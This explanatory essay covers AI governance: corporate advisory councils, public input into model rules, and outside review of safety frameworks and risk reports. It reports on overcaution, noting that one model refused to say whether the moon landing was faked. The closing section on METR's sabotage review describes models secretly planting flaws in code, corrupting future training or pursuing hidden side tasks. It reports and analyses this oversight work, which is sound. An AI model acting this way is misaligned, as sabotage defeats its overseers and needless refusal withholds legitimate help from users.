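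Nobody knows how common the problem would be. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a survey by Vantage Point Counseling Services in which nearly one in three of 1,012 American adults reported having had an intimate or romantic relationship with a chatbot. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The survey covered people's whole lives and defined relationships more loosely, which may explain much of the gap. Neither figure measures how erotic conversations affect people over time.

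The two sides therefore disagreed about several things, and evidence could resolve only some of them. Reliable age checks would address most of the objection about minors but not the one about dependent adults. If research showed that erotic chats rarely cause dependence, the advisers would lose their main factual argument about adults. If it showed that the chats cause dependence in, for example, one user in a hundred, someone would still have to decide whether the enjoyment of the other 99 justified the harm. Neither the council nor a company that would profit from the answer has special authority to decide that.

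When a product doesn't yet exist, the lack of evidence supports the advisers' case for waiting. Adults who want erotica can get it elsewhere while the research goes on, so a delay does them relatively little harm.

### Four other bodies

Google dissolved its external council before its first meeting, so the council never had the chance to disagree with the company. Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019, to advise on issues such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. It had eight members and planned to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April.

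Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board with a better record. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a limited police trial of drones that carry Tasers. A few weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon then announced that it would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings, a much bigger plan than the one the board had rejected.

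The board objected in public. Within days, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, paused the project, but nine board members still resigned because they had lost faith in the company as a partner. As with adult mode, it is hard to say how much the board contributed to the pause, since many other people had condemned the drones. Resigning also meant that those nine members could no longer advise Axon on its next product.

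Anthropic's National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council has a different purpose, which is to help the company find valuable uses of its models in areas such as cybersecurity and intelligence analysis, deepen its partnerships with government and support the development of industry standards. Anthropic (2025) announced it on 27 August 2025 with eleven members, including the former senators Roy Blunt and Jon Tester and a former deputy director of the CIA, David Cohen. Reuters described the aim as closer ties with Washington and its allies. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* describes the council more sceptically, as a way for Anthropic to secure its place in a lucrative market.

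These members could warn Anthropic that a particular military use is dangerous, but the role described in the announcement doesn't include judging whether the company should do such work. The announcement also describes no procedure for objections and no power to bind the company. One member, Richard Fontaine, does have formal power over Anthropic because he also sits on its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

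Meta's Oversight Board is the exception among these bodies because some of its decisions bind the company. Facebook and Instagram users can appeal to it when Meta removes a post or leaves one up, and Meta can refer cases itself. Meta must carry out the board's ruling on the post in question unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's general rules. Meta must respond publicly within 60 days, but it may reject the recommendations.

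A binding ruling can still leave the company a lot of discretion, as the board's best-known case shows. Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. In May, the board upheld the suspension but ruled that Facebook couldn't impose a penalty with no time limit. It gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty, and Facebook chose a two-year suspension.

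### What gives advice its force

| Body | Mandate | Who chose the members | When it gives advice | How disagreement became public | Power to bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Expert Council | Healthy interactions with AI | OpenAI | Before launch, but after Altman had announced adult mode | Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal | None |
| Google's 2019 council | Hard questions about AI ethics | Google | It never met | Employees protested against a member | None |
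| Axon's ethics board | Ethics of AI in police products | Axon | Before launch | The board issued a statement, then nine members resigned | None |
| Anthropic's national security council | Government uses, partnerships and standards | Anthropic | While the company looks for new uses | No public disagreement in the announcement or early coverage | None announced |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Appeals about posts, and advice on rules | Meta chose the first co-chairs, who helped to choose the others | After Meta's decision on a post | The board publishes its rulings | Binding on individual posts only |

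OpenAI's council had a broad mandate, but this helped it little when it disagreed with the company about adult mode. The feature fell within the council's task of defining healthy interactions, and members raised their objections with the company. Anthropic's council has a mandate that gives it less reason to object, so a lack of public disagreement would be weak evidence that its members approve of Anthropic's policies.

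Timing hurt the OpenAI council more. Altman publicly promised adult mode when the council had met only once, for introductions. After that, OpenAI couldn't follow advice to drop the feature without breaking his promise. If OpenAI had asked the same people in September whether it should offer erotica at all, it could have changed its mind without embarrassment. Axon consulted its board before its public announcement, but the announcement made the board's vote look pointless.

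Meta's board can be useful after a decision takes effect because Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed, though the delay may still matter to the person who wrote it. OpenAI couldn't undo the effect of an explicit conversation on a 13-year-old, so a council on adult mode that gave advice only after launch would be too late to protect the first users harmed.

Google's experience suggests that people judge a council by its members before they hear its advice. A company gets little credit for consulting a council made up only of its admirers, but it may lose the support of its own staff if it appoints someone controversial. Letting someone else choose some of the members would make the council more credible, but it might also make a controversial appointment more likely.

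Advisers without a vote can put the most pressure on a company by making their objections public. Axon's board could state its objection under its own name and explain it. The views of OpenAI's council reached the public through leaks, which gave readers a vivid phrase but little of the reasoning behind it. Leaks can also damage the council's work, because a company that expects them may stop telling advisers about sensitive plans.

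Companies could give advisory councils binding power, but the Oversight Board's version wouldn't transfer easily to a product launch. The board applies published rules to individual posts, and a wrong ruling usually does little damage. A ruling on adult mode would decide what hundreds of millions of people may do with ChatGPT, when the rules themselves are in dispute. Meta didn't give its board power over decisions this broad either. When the company ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful conduct in January 2025, the board could criticise the changes but not block them.

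A company could instead give its council the power to delay a launch. If a majority of members objected to a planned feature, the company would have to wait a fixed period, say 60 days, and publish the objection with its reply before launching. The company would still make the final decision and be responsible for the result. In January 2026, this rule would have required OpenAI to state how many minors its age checks missed, what it knew about emotional dependence and why it thought the remaining risk was acceptable. The delay would have made little difference to OpenAI, since it wasn't ready to launch adult mode anyway.

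## What do civil society groups and the public add that specialists cannot?

The members of OpenAI's advisory council could describe how erotic conversations might harm users, but nobody had chosen them to decide how much of that risk adults may accept. A developer can also put that question of value to ordinary citizens or to civil society organisations, which speak for a cause or a group of people.

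### Three kinds of standing

Specialists deserve a hearing because of what they know, and advocacy groups because they speak for a cause or for people whom a rule affects. A charity for people with schizophrenia, for example, can report what its members fear from a company that stores notes about their mental health. A sample of the public speaks for citizens at large. Its members need no expertise or cause, because their claim to be heard comes from how the organisers picked them.

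Advocates can also supply facts. In *Society bears AI risks. It must have a say in AI governance*, Upreti argues that users and civil society groups can detect harms that domain experts and developers miss, especially biases involving a language, a regional practice or a local tradition.

The people an advocacy group speaks for have seldom elected it, and two groups can speak for the same people and disagree. A parents' organisation may want a chatbot to alert families when a teenager discusses sex, while an organisation for gay teenagers may fear such alerts. A sample of the public, by contrast, can miss small groups altogether. If a condition affects one person in 200, a survey of 1,000 people will include about five who have it, but a forum of 100 people has a 61 percent chance of including none.

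Whether a developer should turn to the public or to civil society groups on a value question depends on whom the rule would burden. Whether a chatbot should volunteer political opinions affects most users similarly, so a sample of the public has the best claim to decide. A rule on how long ChatGPT remembers signs of psychosis mainly burdens a few people, and a majority vote of everyone else wouldn't show that the burden is fair. In that case, the developer should give more weight to the people affected and the groups that represent them.

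### How input becomes a rule

| Method | Who takes part | How the input becomes a rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private consultation | People the company invites | Staff revise a draft after reading their comments | Readers rarely learn who objected to what |
| Open comment | Anyone who responds | Staff choose which comments to act on | The people who respond may be untypical |
| Survey | A sample that votes on statements or ranks replies | Researchers turn the most popular choices into rules | Participants react quickly, with little discussion |
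| Deliberative forum | A sample that receives a briefing and discusses the issue | Organisers report the group's conclusions to the company | It takes time, and whoever writes the briefing can influence the result |

OpenAI has used open comment since May 2024, when it published the first draft of its Model Spec. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) says the purpose was to let people "understand and discuss the practical choices involved in shaping model behavior". OpenAI used feedback on that draft when it wrote the next version. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says the company wanted much broader public input in future and was running pilot studies with about 1,000 people.

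In a deliberative forum, participants usually read balanced background material, talk in small groups and put questions to experts. Organisers often ask participants the same questions before and after the forum to see whether the information changed anyone's mind. Meta developed a programme of this kind with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Rose (2026), who was at Meta at the time, writes in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that the programme has since grown into a cross-industry effort that asks people around the world how companies should design AI.

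### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that looks for ways to give the public influence over technology, asked roughly a thousand Americans to propose rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which built on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles. During training, a model compares two possible replies and picks the one that better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." Further training then makes replies like the chosen one more likely.

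A survey company supplied 1,002 adults who resembled the American population in age, gender, income and geography, but its tools didn't let the researchers match participants by race. The researchers also screened out anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The sample therefore represented Americans who already knew a little about generative AI.

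Participants used a version of Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of which came from Anthropic's existing constitution. Each participant had to cast at least 30 votes before adding a statement. Together they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and statements they considered irrelevant, which left 275. Some of the removed statements were substantive. For example, the researchers dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because changing a constitution can't give a model that ability. A participant who wanted Anthropic to build such a feature had no way to ask for it.

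To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers sorted participants into two opinion groups according to their votes and gave each statement a score:

group-aware consensus = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Suppose group A is twice as large as group B. If 86 percent of each group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.74. If 95 percent of group A and 68 percent of group B agree with another statement, overall support is still 86 percent, but the score is 0.65. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the first statement would go into the constitution.

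The formula lets the smaller group block a statement that most participants like, so the process is stricter than majority rule, which is roughly how *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes it. But the formula only protects groups large enough to noticeably affect the vote. If a religious minority made up 2 percent of each opinion group and all its members rejected a statement, the statement's score would barely fall.

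The cut-off was also based mainly on the length of Anthropic's constitution, rather than on how much agreement a rule ought to have. That constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers kept the public's 95 highest-scoring ideas to make the two documents comparable in training. If Anthropic's constitution had been longer, they would have included more of the public's proposals.

About half of the concepts in the public's constitution and Anthropic's overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality, and on making replies easy to understand and suitable for people with disabilities. More than half of its principles encouraged good behaviour, whereas Anthropic's concentrated on discouraging bad behaviour.

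Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models scored almost identically on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and hired raters judged them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the scientific evidence, while the other model refused to answer.

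On a test of political opinions, the public's model resembled Americans slightly less than the other model did. The gap was 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this happened because the public's model more often declined to give opinions. The public had asked for impartiality, and an impartial model would be less likely to repeat the public's political views.

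The experiment has gaps that limit its use as evidence of public consent. The researchers had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution. They also didn't ask participants how to resolve conflicts between principles, and left that to the model. The essay *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* points out that a constitution influences only part of training and doesn't change the company's other development decisions.

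The results didn't bind Anthropic. It later added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

### OpenAI's collective alignment

In 2025, OpenAI asked people to judge replies rather than propose rules. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their answers in their own language.

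Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts to which people might reasonably want different replies. One prompt, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment*, was a request for a steamy novella about honeymooners in Santorini. Participants ranked four replies to each prompt and explained their ranking. They also scored criteria that OpenAI had written and added their own.

OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. Its rankings matched participants' rankings about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness, objectivity and admitting uncertainty. The disagreements mostly involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

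The 80 percent agreement is weaker support for the Spec than it sounds. If it counts how often the ranker and a participant put two replies in the same order, guessing would score 50 percent. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranker had been trained on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec's text.

OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposed rules. In one, a researcher read the participants' answers and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written explanations supported those changes. In the other, a model proposed changes and tested whether they brought the ranker closer to the participants' answers. The automated method can handle far more answers, but it missed some subtleties. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to notice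 an indirect hint of suicidal intent, but the automated method did not make that inference.

Another drawback of having a model draft rules on the public's behalf is that it could tilt them toward more extreme values. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* cites an investigation by The Economist, which compared 25 leading models with a survey of values in 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's.

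OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy, planned product changes and risks that the survey couldn't reveal. OpenAI adopted some, deferred some and rejected others. One of the adopted changes concerned political content, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025). Two that OpenAI didn't adopt would have allowed erotica for adults and political content tailored to particular audiences, as LLMBase's *OpenAI collective alignment Model Spec update survey input from 1,000 global participants* explains.

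OpenAI had reasons to be cautious about participants' views on both political messages and erotica. A participant who sees one tailored political message can't judge what would happen if someone sent a million of them. Participants also judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance, the two dangers OpenAI's advisory council raised a few months later. The council knew more about those dangers, but the participants were a better guide to what adults want from the product. OpenAI never asked people who had heard the council's warnings whether they would still want erotica.

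OpenAI also didn't show participants the final proposals, so nobody checked whether the new rules matched what participants had meant. It did publish the survey data, so outside researchers can draw their own conclusions.

### Comment on Claude's 2026 constitution

Anthropic relied on invited comments for the constitution it published in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) thanks 16 outsiders by name for detailed feedback or discussion, including the philosopher Will MacAskill, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noticed two Catholic clergymen on the list, a pastor with a master's degree in computer science and mathematics and a bishop with a background in moral theology.

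Learn Anthropic's *Claude new constitution*, a summary of the company's announcement, lists the outside experts' fields as law, philosophy, theology and psychology. These fields suit a document on character and values, since a theologian has probably thought harder about forgiveness or temptation than most engineers have. But a bishop wasn't consulted as an elected representative of Catholics, and the acknowledgements don't mention a public survey or name any advocacy organisation.

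Askell and colleagues write that the input they received "has improved the document immensely". They don't describe what the 16 people said, which passages changed or which suggestions Anthropic rejected. Several Claude models also gave feedback and wrote some first drafts. Publishing the names is still useful because readers can ask these people what they thought, but being listed doesn't mean that a person agrees with the document.

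The people Anthropic consulted had more expertise than the participants in the 2023 experiment and could discuss a long text in depth, but Anthropic disclosed much less about their influence. Huang and colleagues published the votes, the scoring formula and the cut-off, so anyone can work out why a statement was included or excluded.

### The dilemma for advocacy groups

An advocacy group that helps a developer may make a product safer for the people the group represents. Thorn's advice on how adults groom children, for example, helped Anthropic improve its detection systems. But the developer can then cite the group whenever someone criticises the developer's record on child safety, including on decisions the group never saw. Tech Policy Press' *Beyond the Facade* uses the term "participation-washing" for consultations that collect criticism and turn it into harmless reports while the company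 keeps full control.

Refusing to take part also has a drawback, since the company may write a worse rule without the group's help. A group that does take part can reduce its risk by agreeing on terms beforehand. It could ask to approve any public use of its name, keep the right to publish its comments, and require a written reply to its main objections. A company that rejects all of these terms probably wants the group's name more than its advice. A group can also stay outside and publish its own tests, as the child-safety organisation Common Sense Media does.

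The choice became harder in 2025, when OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to organisations that had criticised it. At least seven non-profits received them, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The subpoenas were part of OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk, a co-founder who is now a competitor.

One recipient was Encode, a three-person non-profit that helped draft SB 53, a California law that requires large AI companies to be more open about safety. Krietzberg (2025) reports in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* that OpenAI served two subpoenas in early August, one to Encode and one to Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Calvin, quoted by TheZvi in *OpenAI #15*, said a sheriff's deputy knocked on his door as he and his wife sat down for dinner.

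According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Calvin says OpenAI demanded his communications about SB 53 with lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees. He believes the company used the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate critics, and he denies that Musk funds Encode or was behind the law. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, received a similar demand that covered journalists and other advocacy groups. He said he would happily have answered if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him. Both organisations had criticised OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company, which regulators in California and Delaware were about to rule on.

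Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether its critics had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He pointed out that Encode had sided with Musk early in the dispute, and said using a sheriff to deliver a subpoena was standard procedure. He also said OpenAI hadn't opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments on harmonising it with other standards. The report *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* states instead that OpenAI had publicly fought the legislation.

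Kwon's explanation fits the questions about Musk and about who funded the groups. It fits less well the demand for all documents on SB 53 and its "potential impact on OpenAI", although messages about the law could in principle have revealed cooperation with a competitor. OpenAI's intent is unclear from the public accounts.

The subpoenas were a burden, whatever the intention. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. If an organisation now helps OpenAI with a draft policy while lobbying for stricter laws, it has reason to worry that the company may later demand its private messages. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the subpoenas and argued that OpenAI should avoid becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He said that speaking out might put his career at risk.

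### Can the public govern a technical subject?

In an October article, *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) argues that a few executives and officials are making decisions about AI in private meetings. Her examples include the voluntary safety accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September, and a standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up and funding. The companies modelled it on the body that American stockbrokers use to regulate themselves, but Austin objects that a federal agency supervises the brokers' body and none would supervise this one. She thinks legitimate governance must at least be representative, transparent and accountable.

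She cites polls in which 57 percent of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation of AI, 63 percent wanted a pause to put safeguards in place, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". These figures show that many people want more control over AI companies, but not which rules they would choose if they knew the drawbacks of each. A government or company would therefore need more than polls to meet Austin's first condition.

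One reply to Austin is that the public doesn't know enough. Researchers who organise deliberative forums partly agree, writing in Stanford CDDRL's *Let the Public Govern AI* that AI policy is often so complex and changes so fast that everyday perspectives are hard to capture. Anthropic's experiment suggests the same difficulty, since the researchers got usable data only after excluding people unfamiliar with the technology.

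This is a good objection to asking a random sample of people how to secure a model against theft or which virology questions it should refuse. It is a much weaker objection to asking them what the rules should aim for. Rose proposes that the public define the values and priorities and that experts work out how to implement them. The two tasks overlap somewhat, because people often revise their priorities when they learn what is feasible, but a briefing can deal with much of that.

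*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) suggests one way for the US public to help choose the constitutions used to train AI models. A council of 100 randomly selected citizens would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing on AI. It would choose three constitutions from those submitted by companies, researchers and members of the public, but wouldn't write any itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would test how models trained on each one perform. Companies could ignore the council's choice, but would lose access to federal contracts that required one of the three constitutions.

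The other objection is that public consultation is too slow. This is hard to fix. Frazier's plan would give citizens the knowledge they lack, but the three months of briefing would delay their answer. A survey is quicker but leaves them less informed. Both are too slow for an emergency, such as deciding whether to shut down a model that has started attacking other companies' computers.

However, many value questions stay the same from one model to the next, so a developer can ask them in advance. A briefed sample of the public could decide how much worse it is to give a minor the adult version of a chatbot than to restrict an adult. Engineers could then apply that answer whenever their age estimates improved. The sample would need to meet again only if the consequences changed, for example if new research showed that the adult version was more harmful than people had assumed.

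The public's limited knowledge and the slowness of consulting it don't justify secrecy either. A company can publish whom it asked, what they said and why it disagreed without waiting for a citizens' council. Both experiments were fairly transparent and made some effort to be representative, but neither made the company accountable to the people it asked. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* similarly argues that when companies cite public participation, the public must also be able to contest their decisions.

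Several writers want the process to be independent of AI companies. Zhang, who ran a public assembly on AI, recommends in *Public Participation Is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* that assemblies be publicly funded so that they are independent of corporate interests. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, goes further and proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity as a whole and is independent of AI companies and national governments. A company could not choose an independent assembly's questions, but it could still ignore the answers unless a law or contract required it to act on them.

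OpenAI's decisions on erotica show how much freedom a company keeps without such a requirement. In August 2025, it decided not to follow the survey participants' preference for allowing erotica. Seven weeks later, Altman announced that verified adults would get it. OpenAI's account of the survey describes no procedure for consulting the participants again or telling them why its answer had changed.

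## How do outsiders check the risk claims behind a safety framework?

The public can help decide how much risk of a catastrophe is acceptable, but it can't tell whether a particular model stays within that limit, because that is mostly a question of fact and the developer holds most of the evidence. A developer with a safety framework has to show that it has judged its models' dangerous abilities correctly and that the promised safeguards work. Outside reviewers can check both claims if the developer gives them enough evidence.

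### The five steps of the argument

The developer first describes a threat. It then sets a capability threshold at which the threat becomes serious, tests whether a model has reached it, adds safeguards if it has, and concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies this to known chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the threshold when it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. The safeguards include classifiers that guard against dangerous requests, access controls for trusted users, and rewards for people who find ways around the protections. The conclusion should be a strong argument that people with this basic training won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing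 its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

Outside experts can help at every step, but each step requires different expertise and different evidence.

| Step | What an outsider can ask | Who can answer | What they need to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Is this how an attack would happen, and is a likelier one missing? | Biosecurity and intelligence specialists | The full scenario, including details too dangerous to publish |
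| Threshold | Would a model just below this line be safe enough? | The same specialists, and the public on how much risk to accept | The exact definition, the reasons for it and any earlier version |
| Test | Would the test have revealed the ability if the model had it? | Scientists in the field and specialists in testing models | The questions, the raw results and a version of the model that doesn't refuse |
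| Safeguard | Can a determined attacker get around it? | Security specialists | The working safeguard and records of its failures |
| Conclusion | Do the earlier steps support it? | Risk analysts | The whole argument and the evidence the company left out |

An expert who sees only one step can't vouch for the conclusion. If a developer has a 90 percent chance of getting each of the first four steps right, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that all four are right is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent.

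OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm, or add evidence to, the company's claims about critical capabilities and safeguards. An outsider given that task may never get to ask whether OpenAI chose the right threshold.

Some thresholds are hard to check without private information. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research. In Anthropic's example of doubling, an ordinary year triples both the computing power used to train a model and the efficiency of the algorithms, so the "effective" scale grows by 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for growth of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Only someone with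 access to Anthropic's measurements can tell whether the company's own research has sped up that much.

### What twelve companies promise on paper

A reviewer needs to know what a company promised before checking its evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the frameworks that twelve companies published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The researchers, who worked at SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 grades, they published the passage they relied on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company that disputes a grade can point to what it thinks they got wrong.

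Anthropic got the highest overall score, 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best score any company achieved on each criterion would get 54 percent, which the researchers call the "peer ceiling."

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
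| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The governance criteria matter most for outside scrutiny because they cover audit, transparency, board oversight and people whose job is to challenge decisions. They also show the widest gap between the median and the ceiling. For example, Anthropic scored 75 percent for describing an executive responsible for risk, but the median was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance from older industries, while some methods of analysing AI risk don't exist yet.

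Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. Most companies also use phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development and don't make clear who has the final say, so a reviewer can't show that a company broke such a promise.

The grades measure only what the documents contain. A company could write an excellent framework and ignore it, or take precautions it never wrote down. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that their scoring involves judgement, and that low scores may be natural in an industry much younger than aviation.

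Anthropic has since rewritten its framework, so the 34 percent figure doesn't apply to the current one. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, introduced regular risk reports and a procedure for outside experts to review them. But it also weakened Anthropic's earlier commitment to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now separates its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace of development.

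GovAI's analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, finds that the risk reports improve transparency but still rely largely on what the company reports about itself. It also argues that being honest about constraints is better than making promises a company wouldn't keep, but warns that competitors may use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Stelling and colleagues would probably score Anthropic higher for the risk reports and lower for weakening its commitments, since they value commitments that don't depend on what competitors do.

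### How the review of a risk report works

Anthropic's policy sets out the procedure for a risk report that gets a full external review:

1. Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report and decide what to do about the models.
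4. They send the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust.
5. Within a week of that, the external reviewers receive a version with few or no redactions. They can ask follow-up questions.
6. Anthropic asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days.

The reviewers judge whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound. They also explain where they disagree and what would reduce the risk. They assess the redactions too, including whether any hidden passage matters to their disagreements, which helps readers who will never see those passages.

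The reviewers have limited influence because the chief executive may have made the decision before they start. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board considers a report, and that it may require this later.

A full review is required only if Anthropic has concluded that a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public report also omits so much that readers can't meaningfully assess its conclusions. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review and has had to approve the reviewers, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026).

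### METR and the survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic invited METR to review this part of the report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows how much a reviewer can learn from private documents.

Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that those tests could no longer measure how capable it was. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that, on the key question, none of the 16 thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

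Five of them had at first answered differently, three saying it was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question as Anthropic meant it. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no".

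METR also obtained the survey questions and found that the lowest probability an employee could choose was "less than 50 percent". The result would have been the same whether all 16 thought the chance was 40 percent or 1 percent. The wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told employees at the start of the survey that it would use the results to decide whether the model had reached the next safety level, and it put the crucial question under a heading about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents and an option for chances below 1 percent.

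A better survey would still have left a gap in the argument. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation, but METR pointed out that if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, progress might still speed up enough to cause the dangers Anthropic had in mind. Anthropic's report also assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as weapons research. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it. METR didn't investigate the assumption deeply because it lacked expertise in weapons and cybersecurity, so a whole report may need more than one reviewer.

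METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, though it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It was persuaded by other evidence, including its own tests and the fact that the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Evidence from public use exists only after a model is released, so it can't help a company decide whether to release its next one.

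For a pilot review the year before, METR (2025) had interviewed key Anthropic employees, but this time it received only summaries of the conversations with the five employees. It therefore couldn't fully check whether anyone had felt pressure to change an answer, though it saw no reason to expect strong pressure. It also didn't judge whether Anthropic should have published the material it had shared privately with METR.

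The review took longer than the 30 days in Anthropic's procedure, which didn't bind this voluntary review. METR received the extra material on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and finished on 27 April. METR (2026) published two versions of the results on 8 May. In the original, METR judges the report as Anthropic wrote it, and in the updated version it allows for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. Allowing for them removed one significant criticism, about the miscounted answer, and one minor criticism. The corrections would make the description of the survey accurate, but they wouldn't make the survey better at detecting danger.

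### The sabotage review

METR had already reviewed another Anthropic report on the same model, Opus 4.6. In that report, Anthropic assessed whether the model might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by planting hidden flaws in code or corrupting the training of future models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the full text, including five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public.

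Anthropic had marked four of the passages as intellectual property and one as a matter of public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. It judged that publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic and told readers little more about the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. The hidden text had little influence on METR's conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, rather than relying on Anthropic alone.

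METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and the answers eased some of its concerns and raised others. Anthropic disclosed that its scan of training tasks for incentives to seek power had failed on 4 percent of them. METR reduced its criticism from significant to minor because people had also done a basic check of those tasks and Anthropic supplied the results of further scans. Anthropic also admitted to faults in an experiment on whether the model could secretly carry out a suspicious side task, and said it had probably overstated the model's ability to do this. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments contained unnoticed errors.

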